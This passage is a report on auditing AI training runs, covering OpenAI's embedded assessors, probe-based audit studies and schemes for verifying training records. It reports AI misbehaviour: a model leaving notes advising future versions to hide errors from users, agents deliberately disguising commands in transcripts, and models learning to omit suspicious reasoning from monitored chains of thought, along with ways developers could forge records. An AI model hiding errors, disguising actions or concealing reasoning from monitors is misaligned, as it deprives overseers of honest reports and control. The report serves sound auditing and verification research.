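OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the first detailed arrangement on 16 November and named four assessors. The company linked the programme to the White House accord and said the work would complement its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation", depending on the assessment, and may talk to the people responsible. The list doesn't include loss curves or other telemetry, though the documentation and monitoring systems might contain them.

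| Assessor | Task | Planned view of training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected checkpoints, training data, RL results and records of interventions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Checkpoints, answers the model wrote in training, and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The model's internals |
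| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests used in post-training |

Apollo's arrangement bears most directly on training records. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will first examine the claim that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls. They will receive RL results with the available reasoning and rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

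METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run and can adjust its searches and experiments as it learns more. Goodfire's work is the closest to structural measurement, because its researchers specialise in analysing what happens inside models. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the arrangement looks like contract work.

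Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions.

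Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme's assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

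Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The assessors will see the kind of non-public information that the AAL-2 assurance level requires, but OpenAI still selects much of it, and no assessor is looking at the company as a whole.

### Where more access stopped helping

Companies resist giving auditors access, so it is useful to know how much it helps them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied the probes' access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, then its internal layers one at a time, starting at the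 output end. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the size of the probe.

| Task | Models audited | Gain from more access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect when a developer has substituted the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises by 0.08 with raw scores, 0.06 with the last internal layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first | Little beyond about 100 queries per model |
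| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Score rises by 0.13 with the internal layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The score in the second and third tasks is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

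In the first task, the answers contained the information the auditor needed, so asking more questions worked better than looking inside the model. In the second, a probe that saw only the answers scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the internals helped there because it is much harder to fake matching internal activity than to produce a false answer.

For lie detection, a probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score when it had 3,000 transcripts. Unlike the other three models, the one from Mistral had useful information to extract at deeper layers, and extra data could make up for missing access.

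The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one new kind of lie, detection was slightly worse with access to internal layers than with word probabilities alone, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. More access can therefore leave an auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

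Goyal and colleagues found that access helped most when the answers alone could not settle the question, and that the useful amount varied with the task. These findings apply to training records only by analogy, because the study did not test access to training logs, training data or earlier checkpoints, and two of its tasks used small artificial classifiers. If these findings also hold for training records, an auditor would do better to request the records relevant to a particular claim than to demand the whole archive.

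### Finished models or training records?

There is a good case for auditing only the finished model. That is the model people will use, and if it can help someone build a weapon, it is just as dangerous however it was trained. Auditors can give the same test to models from different companies without learning how any of them were made. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of more independent auditors with less access, and tests of finished models suit the larger group. With such tests, auditors also don't have to read enormous records whose meaning experts may dispute, as they do with loss spikes and stage boundaries.

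The main weakness of this approach is that a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Training records can help an auditor decide how much to trust a clean result.

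Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. In reinforcement learning, the developer decides whether the scorer sees this reasoning. If the scorer sees it and penalizes suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out while still misbehaving. The model has less incentive to hide them if the scorer sees only the result. If a finished model's reasoning looks innocent, an outsider cannot tell from the text whether the model learned to write that way because suspicious thoughts were penalized.

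An auditor could work out what the scorer read from the scoring code and a sample of the model's answers and rewards. The rewards alone would not be enough, because each is just a number. Apollo would have good reason to ask for the code, because it has to judge whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. But these records would show only whether the scorer had direct access to the reasoning. The model might still have learned to hide its reasoning by training on data written by another model.

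Other important facts also come from the history of a run:

- **A trend during training.** Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asks as RL progresses. A test of the final model could find the preference, but only earlier checkpoints show that more training strengthened it.
- **Behaviour that later disappeared.** While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News. If a developer trains such behaviour away, the released model may pass every test. Records of the intervention would show what the developer changed, and an auditor could then test whether the behaviour had really gone.
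- **Practice on the test.** Test questions can turn up in the training data, as they did at Marin, and a high score then means much less.

Some experimental evidence also favours deeper access. In an auditing exercise by Samuel Marks and others, which Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The exercise doesn't show how much the training data contributed by itself, and it didn't involve loss curves or other telemetry.

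On this evidence, auditors should still start with the finished model and add the records that could change how they interpret its test results. Scoring code, interventions and a few well-chosen checkpoints meet that standard now. A loss curve or an LLC curve might help an auditor choose checkpoints, but the case for including one in every audit is weaker.

The auditor also needs a way to check that the records are complete and accurate. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. The investigators also took 100 messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had deliberately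 disguised, mostly as small experiments, so records can be wrong even when the company hands them over in good faith. An auditor of a training run could do a similar check by running the scoring code on a sample of stored answers and comparing the results with the logged rewards.

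## How can replaying parts of a run check a training record?

The loss curve an auditor receives is usually a file the developer wrote. The developer could have smoothed the curve, cut out a failed stretch or copied the numbers from another run, and the file would look just as convincing. The auditor needs a way to check the record against the computation that produced the model.

Researchers have proposed checking a training record in two steps. First, the developer makes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it. Later, someone else replays parts of the run to see whether they give the recorded result. This literature calls the developer the prover, and the auditor or regulator who checks the developer's claim the verifier.

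### Fixing the record in advance

Commitments rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Suppose a developer sends a regulator the hash of each checkpoint on the day it saves the file. If the developer later hands over a different checkpoint, the hashes won't match. The regulator learns nothing about the weights from the hashes alone.

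A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The developer hashes the checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, called the root, is left. If Marin had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of its 192,000-step run, a single root would commit Marin to all 192. Marin could then prove that any one checkpoint belonged to the tree by supplying eight other hashes. The checkpoints themselves would take up far more space than the hashes, about 74 TB at the Solar Open cluster's rate of twelve bytes per parameter.

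A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but the developer could have committed to an invented record. A verifier can test for this by replaying part of the run. The verifier loads a committed checkpoint, trains from it on the committed data with the committed settings, and compares the result with the next committed checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026) sets out one such scheme, in which every commitment includes any optimizer state needed to resume training.

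The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme in which a scientist publishes a Merkle root after each epoch, or full pass through the data. The verifier then chooses segments using a random number that did not exist when the scientist published the root, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds much more than one epoch of checkpoints.

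That saves storage, but it destroys checkpoints that an auditor might later want for structural measurements. Large language models are also often trained on most of their data only once, so a frontier developer would have to commit and delete at shorter intervals.

### Proof-of-Learning

Checking a training run by replaying parts of it began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a thief who steals a model and claims to have trained it. The true owner should have the intermediate states of the run, which the thief lacks. The team also wanted to check the work of untrusted computers that share a training job.

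The prover saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data points went into each batch, hashes of those data points, and the training settings. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can have it timestamped. In a dispute, the verifier first examines the starting weights, which must either look like random numbers from a standard distribution or come with a proof of their own. The statistical test for randomness is strict. On average, one of the team's two test models failed it after seven training steps, and the other failed after one.

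The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and replays the largest moves in each epoch. To explain this choice, Jia and colleagues describe a thief who trains a new model briefly from random weights, then jumps to the stolen weights and continues training from there. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, only one step out of 78,000 is false. A verifier who replayed 200 random steps would have a one in 390 chance of finding it. Replaying the largest step in each epoch also takes 200 replays but would find the jump, because it is much larger than any genuine update. A thief who knew this rule could design the forgery to evade it, so the team suggests adding random checks.

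Proof-of-Learning protects against a cheat who wants to use less computing power than the original run did. A regulator is dealing with a developer who did train the model, has the true record, and may be willing to use extra computing power to hide part of it.

### Snapshots on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for that problem, to help governments enforce rules on companies or on one another. It has three parts:

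- **On the chip.** At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of that copy where the developer cannot change it.
- **At the data centre.** The developer keeps a training transcript for every run. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
- **In the supply chain.** Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors know which chips to sample from.

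During an inspection, the inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for physical tampering. Only some chips need inspecting, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If a share *q* of the chips carries evidence of a prohibited run, an inspector who wants to find at least one with probability *p* has to examine

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. Shavit estimates *q* as

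q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−rT))

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the operations one chip performs per day, T is the inspection period in days, C is the number of chips the developer owns, and *r* is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the share of chips the run needs, and the second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot.

A developer with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 3,800 of them to complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. With one snapshot every ten days, 95 per cent of those chips will have saved a snapshot, so *q*, the share of all the developer's chips that hold one from the run, is about 3.6 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection then requires inspecting a little over 60 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 771 a year, and 24,300 a year for a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 30 times smaller. The guarantee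 covers only runs of at least twice the prohibited size, because a snapshot from the first half could have come from a permitted run.

Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million more advanced chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The chips are a bigger obstacle than staffing because many already sold lack the necessary security features, and Scher and Thiergart judged that logging weights on chips was one to five years away.

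Shavit proposes that developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. But the scheme depends on a reliable way to tell a true transcript from a false one, a problem Shavit did not solve.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied how a developer could prove which data had produced a model. Researchers had already shown that early schemes could accept false proofs, and the team designed its tests to catch every published attack.

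The training transcript in the method records the data, code, settings and checkpoints, as well as the order in which the model saw the data and the run's random seeds. The developer gives all of it to the verifier, on the assumption that the verifier will keep it secret.

**The seed.** Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A random seed, a number that a program expands into a long random-looking sequence, determines both. A developer who could choose the seed freely might search for a false dataset that seemed to lead to the real model. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate the seed from the data:

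s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, the *d*s are the documents in the dataset, ∘ joins strings together, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the developer chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. Changing a single letter in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the data. The developer cannot tailor documents to steer the model towards a chosen result, because it must fix the documents before it can know the starting weights.

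The developer can also set aside the last documents in the shuffled order as a held-out set that the model never trains on. If the developer adds data partway through, it calculates a new seed for each addition. Many runs would need this, since developers such as Meta change their data during training.

**The memorisation test.** A model predicts a document slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this brief overfitting as

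M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on document d

where W is a checkpoint. In their experiments, M was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the document, and then faded. Each segment of data therefore leaves a mark on the checkpoint that follows it, and a verifier can look for that mark without repeating any training.

The test uses the change in M from one checkpoint to the next. To check the data order, the verifier samples documents from a segment and counts how many have a change above the median for the whole dataset. If the developer has given the wrong order, about half will. If 560 out of 1,000 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 10,000, so the claimed order fits much better than a random one.

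A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about one in ten should fall in the lowest tenth of held-out changes. Few documents that the model trained on fall that low. If 4 per cent of all the documents in a segment do, the developer skipped at most about 40 per cent of the segment's documents.

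The memorisation test measures training dynamics, and the result is evidence about whether a record is true. Checking a record requires less understanding of the measurement than monitoring for dangerous capabilities would, because a verifier only has to know that honest training reliably produces the change in M, not what the change implies about the model's behaviour.

That reliability is still uncertain. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and three Pythia models, and was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened late in training as the learning rate fell, and in the smallest Pythia model it was faint by the last checkpoints. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the pattern may be clearer in them, but it may not hold under every training method.

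**Choosing what to replay.** The verifier runs these tests on every segment and lists a segment as suspicious if it may have skipped too much data, if the held-out loss jumps, or if the weights moved unusually far compared with nearby segments. A segment that fails the data-order test calls for either outright rejection or further investigation, which can include replay. The verifier then adds some segments to the list at random, because a developer who trained on extra data in every segment would make all the weight changes larger, and none would stand out.

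Finally, the verifier replays the segments on the list. It divides the distance between the replayed and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved over the segment, and rejects or investigates the transcript if the result is above a set tolerance.

The tests before replay take about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute (4 × 0.01 × ⅓). They require four loss calculations for 1 per cent of the documents, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the document. Replays take additional compute, in proportion to how much of the run the verifier repeats.

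### Four false claims

Choi and colleagues ran their tests mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. Then they simulated developers making false claims.

| False claim | How the team simulated it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs were one run | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights moved unusually far, and later checkpoints showed no trace of earlier data |
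| Invented checkpoints came from training | Trained to the fifth checkpoint, then blended those weights with a final set | The memorisation pattern was missing |
| The model trained on data that it never saw | Skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | The estimate of skipped data was higher than for honest segments, even at 5 per cent |
| The model trained only on the declared data | Added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent more data in the form of code, to one segment | The weights moved unusually far, and replay gave different weights |

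The invented checkpoints show that loss curves can mislead. The team could choose the blends so that the held-out loss looked normal. An auditor who recalculated the curve from those checkpoints would have confirmed it, even though no training had taken place between them.

In the last case, the memorisation test found nothing, because the verifier can test only documents it knows about. Detection depended on the extra data moving the weights far enough to be noticed. A small amount of added code was enough because it was a different kind of text from the rest.

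These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and from attacks that the designers chose. Choi and colleagues call the method an initial proposal and do not claim that it would stop every cheat.

### How much does the verifier have to replay?

If a fraction *f* of a run's steps is false and the verifier replays *k* steps at random, the probability of catching at least one false step is

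1 − (1 − f)^k

| False steps | 300 replayed | 3,000 replayed | 30,000 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false step, the verifier needs to replay about 3/*f* randomly chosen steps, where *f* is the fraction of steps recorded falsely. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run. If 1 per cent of steps are false, about 300 replayed steps are enough whether the run has 100,000 steps or ten million. Random replay is therefore efficient against widespread falsehoods, such as a misreported dataset or learning rate.

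Isolated falsehoods are much harder to find. If one of Marin's 192,000 steps were false, 300 random replays would have a 0.16 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance would require replaying 95 per cent of the run. Replaying longer segments doesn't help. If one of 192 segments were false, replaying ten would give a 5 per cent chance of finding it for 5 per cent of the compute. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about joined runs, where only the join is false, and find that running tests that need little compute on every segment is a more practical defence.

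A 26 per cent chance of exposure may still be enough to deter a company that faces a large fine. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who will cheat only if it is very likely to get away with it.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false step it replays. If it recognised only half of them, 300 replays at *f* = 1 per cent would catch at least one false step 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. The share it recognises depends on how closely an honest replay matches the record.

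### Why honest replays differ

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU split them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences grow.

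Jia and colleagues measured how the gap between a training run and its repeat grows in two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. They expressed the gap as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. After a single step, it was 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. After a full run with the same starting weights and batches, it was 96 per cent for ResNet-20 and 82 per cent for ResNet-50, so by this measure an honest repeat looks almost like an unrelated model. Replaying short segments avoids this problem because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, and checkpoints about one epoch apart were close enough to keep the gap small.

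The verifier still has to set a tolerance. Honest developers will fail if it is too strict, but if it is too loose, a developer can make any change that moves the weights by less than the tolerance without being caught. Software settings that force a GPU to add numbers in a fixed order help only partly. They cut the whole-run gap to 57 per cent for ResNet-20 but made no difference for ResNet-50. They also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

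Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to make replayed results match exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Occasionally, a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer keeps a log of how it rounded the results near a boundary, and the auditor follows the log wherever its own GPU might have rounded the other way.

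Using this method, the researchers reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2. The auditor had to correct no more than about 25 roundings per step. When results match exactly, the verifier can compare hashes instead of setting a tolerance. If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different Merkle root from the trainer, the two can work down their trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about eight comparisons for 192 checkpoints.

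The method requires considerable extra time and storage. The prototype took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 18 to 20 MB per step, far less than the 2.78 GB needed to save the weights at each step. But those steps used only 512 tokens each. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, one of Marin's 34-million-token batches would produce more than a terabyte, even with a model as small as GPT-2. The researchers see room for improvement, since the auditor used only a tiny fraction of the logged roundings, and they left training across many machines to later work.

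Another approach is to write the basic operations so that every chip adds numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduces RepOps, a library of such operations, and reports about 60 per cent overhead for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one type of GPU. Open-1B's developers used RepOps for a whole pretraining run, and the release includes the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware, including a laptop processor, and get exactly the same weights. However, the model's main matrix calculations run several times slower than with standard software.

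Frontier developers are unlikely to accept that slowdown voluntarily. Shavit thought an overhead of 1 per cent would meet much less resistance than one of 20 per cent. For now, a regulator replaying part of a frontier run would probably have to accept results that match the record within a tolerance.

### What replay cannot show

The most important gap is small amounts of undeclared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such data if it were confined to a few segments. Random replay would probably skip those segments, the memorisation test cannot check for unknown documents, and the weights might not move far enough to raise suspicion. This data could still create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or include copyrighted text. The method can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

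Exact replay would solve only part of this problem. It would expose any extra document in a segment that the verifier replayed, but the verifier would still have to choose which segment to replay. With Open-1B, many volunteers might avoid that choice by sharing the work of replaying every step, which they could do only because its developers have published everything.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, and a growing one as developers put more compute into it. The model writes much of its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot hash that data beforehand to fix the seed. A verifier could still repeat the weight updates from the stored answers and scores. This would show that the answers led to the weights, but would not rule out that the developer constructed the answers afterwards to fit.

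Even for pretraining, a successful replay shows only that the declared calculation leads from one checkpoint to the next. Baker and colleagues would also restrict which calculations count as legitimate. For example, the code should have the recognisable structure of ordinary training, and replacing some of the data should change the result in the expected way. Replaying a declared run also cannot reveal a separate, undeclared one. Compute accounting and chip tracking address that problem.

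Within those limits, replay can verify a great deal. Scher and Thiergart say it covers practically every property of a run, including the model's design, settings and data. An auditor who had confirmed a series of checkpoints this way could recalculate a loss curve or an LLC curve from them without relying on the developer's figures. This would not make it any clearer whether the curve indicated anything dangerous.

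These checks require the developer to let someone else handle its weights, data and code. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have checked, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, the machines would run the tests, and only the results would leave. Other researchers want to avoid handing over the files at all by using zero-knowledge proofs or signed records made during training, as in *Training Witnesses* (2026).

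## Can a run be verified without revealing the model and the data?

A developer may refuse to load its weights, data and code onto a cluster it shares with a regulator, even if both sides have inspected the cluster. It could instead produce the evidence on its own machines and hand over only that, but the regulator would then have to trust the output of computers that the developer controls. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with software that signs a record of every update, with cryptographic proofs that a calculation was correct, and with chips that sign statements about the programs they run.

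### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, presents software that writes a certificate as training proceeds. They built it so researchers could prove how they trained the models in their papers, but a regulator faces much the same problem.

The certificate is a chain of signed records, one for each update. Each record contains hashes of the batch of data and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The "after" fingerprints in one record have to match the "before" fingerprints in the next, so the developer can't swap in different weights between updates. The software signs each record with a new key and then retires that key, which stops anyone from signing a replacement later.

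Recording all the weights at every update would be far too slow. The software therefore multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed random matrix Q with fewer columns, and hashes the much smaller result:

fingerprint = hash(W × Q)

A change to one row of W can leave this product the same only if it alters more weights in that row than Q has columns. If Q has 20 columns, the change must alter at least 21 weights. So a developer can't edit only a few weights without changing the fingerprint. Edits to more weights could still leave it unchanged, and the developer can look for them because the certificate reveals Q.

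The second check is to replay some of the updates. In the tests, the software repeated about 1 per cent of them on the developer's own GPUs while training continued. After the developer has committed to an update's result, the software uses secret material and a hash of the record to choose whether to repeat it. Abandoning a run and starting again counts as a failure. The software also fixes the compiled program that performs each update and limits the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide documents inside it and train on them without recording them.

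At this rate, replay would catch a developer who used false data in 300 updates about 95 per cent of the time, but it would miss a single false update 99 per cent of the time. The mathematical guarantee is weaker still against a direct edit to the weights designed to preserve the fingerprint. In the worst case, detection depends on the one randomly chosen weight that each replay compares, so an edit to 21 of 2 billion weights would almost certainly escape. Liu and Sharma tried a related attack on a model with 100 million parameters. They adjusted the finished weights to change the model's answers on chosen text while keeping the fingerprint as constant as possible, but every attempt they graphed was still detectable from the fingerprint. This is reassuring, but the method's designers ran the test themselves, on one small model.

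The software records the training data by hashing every fixed-length sequence of tokens, so someone who has a document can check whether the developer trained on it. The developer can also use these hashes to prove that it did not train on a document, such as a set of test questions, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test can't prove.

The team tested the system on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. When they substituted, added or removed training data, the system almost always detected any amount that earlier research had found large enough to plant a harmful behaviour. However, they spread the altered data evenly over the run. If an attacker packed it into a few batches, fewer replays would include it.

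Training the 2.02-billion-parameter model, split across two H100 GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier needs only a single processor core to check the certificate as the records arrive, and doesn't have to store them all. The time overhead of up to 19 per cent is close to the 20 per cent that Shavit expected developers to resist, and nobody has measured it on thousands of GPUs. It may not increase with size, because the software does some of its work while GPUs are waiting for one another, which happens often in large clusters.

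The method hides the training data and the training procedure, but not the model. Besides the certificate, the verifier needs the starting weights, the starting optimizer state and the final weights. This isn't a problem if the developer is going to release the weights anyway, but a closed developer would have to give a regulator its most valuable file or let the regulator run the check on the developer's premises.

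The verifier also has to trust the attestation program, which holds the signing keys and runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to protect the keys, and they assume that the developer can't forge or alter the program's behaviour or extract its code. That is a strong assumption about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and full control of the machine. The system has not had a professional security audit. Instead, the team asked an AI agent running on Kimi K3 to produce a convincing false certificate, and the agent failed after eight hours. A developer with a billion-dollar model at stake could try for much longer. The paper also describes a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the disguised program, but the team chose the program because it is faster.

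### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The auditor does not have to trust any program on the developer's machines, because a proof of a false statement would fail verification no matter how the developer produced it.

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the prover rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers below a large prime with arithmetic that wraps around. It commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results, then shows that these hidden values satisfy the equations. A common technique called sumcheck handles matrix multiplication, where every entry of the result is a long sum. It checks a sum of 2^n terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and a prover who has cheated will almost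 certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Such a proof is quick to check but slow to make, for two reasons given in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which in training includes all the gradients. Proving one LoRA fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB chip only because the prover works through the layers one at a time.

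That figure comes from VeriLoRA, a system that proves single fine-tuning steps. Its developers reported that proving a step took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter model. With 64 tokens of text, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it, and with 2,048 tokens it took 11,100 times as long.

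Even if proving a run took only a thousand times as much compute as the training itself, proving 54 days of training would occupy the same machines for about 148 years. LoRA is also an easier case than pretraining, because most of the weights never change and the prover can reuse its commitment to them, whereas pretraining changes every weight at every step.

The table lists the resources that several systems needed, as reported by their developers. The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the figures show only the general scale. The times exclude committing to the weights, except for ZkAudit's.

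| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others (2023) | A whole training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| ZkAudit | One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Language model, 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
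| Liang and colleagues | A checkpoint's loss on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion | 2.2 minutes |

Better engineering may not close the gap soon. Xia and colleagues made four changes that they expected to speed up another prover, zkLLM, but the gains and losses cancelled out, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also reviewed 20 designs for speeding up proofs with special hardware, and only three had been evaluated on a neural network.

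### Proving the result instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps by proving only how well a checkpoint performs. The auditor and the developer agree on what to measure, such as the loss, and the developer commits to the checkpoint. The auditor chooses the test text only after that commitment. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights gave the stated result. Because the developer can't change the weights after seeing the text, it can't tune the model to pass.

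Generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights. These times are estimates, since the team timed the parts of the calculation separately on made-up inputs and added them up. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

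The method does not cover training, but a developer could apply it to a series of checkpoints and give an auditor a verified loss curve without handing over any weights. At the rate the team reports, committing to a 13-billion-parameter checkpoint would take about half an hour on one GPU, so 192 checkpoints would take about four days. Each point on the curve would be based on only 512 tokens unless the developer did more work. A more serious problem is that the proofs would not show that the checkpoints came from one run, or from training at all. Choi and colleagues invented checkpoints and blended them to give a normal-looking loss, and those checkpoints would pass.

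*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose, with a proof that it is correct. In principle, that function could be a structural measurement. But the developer has to prove the training first, and the reported cost is for a model about 100,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

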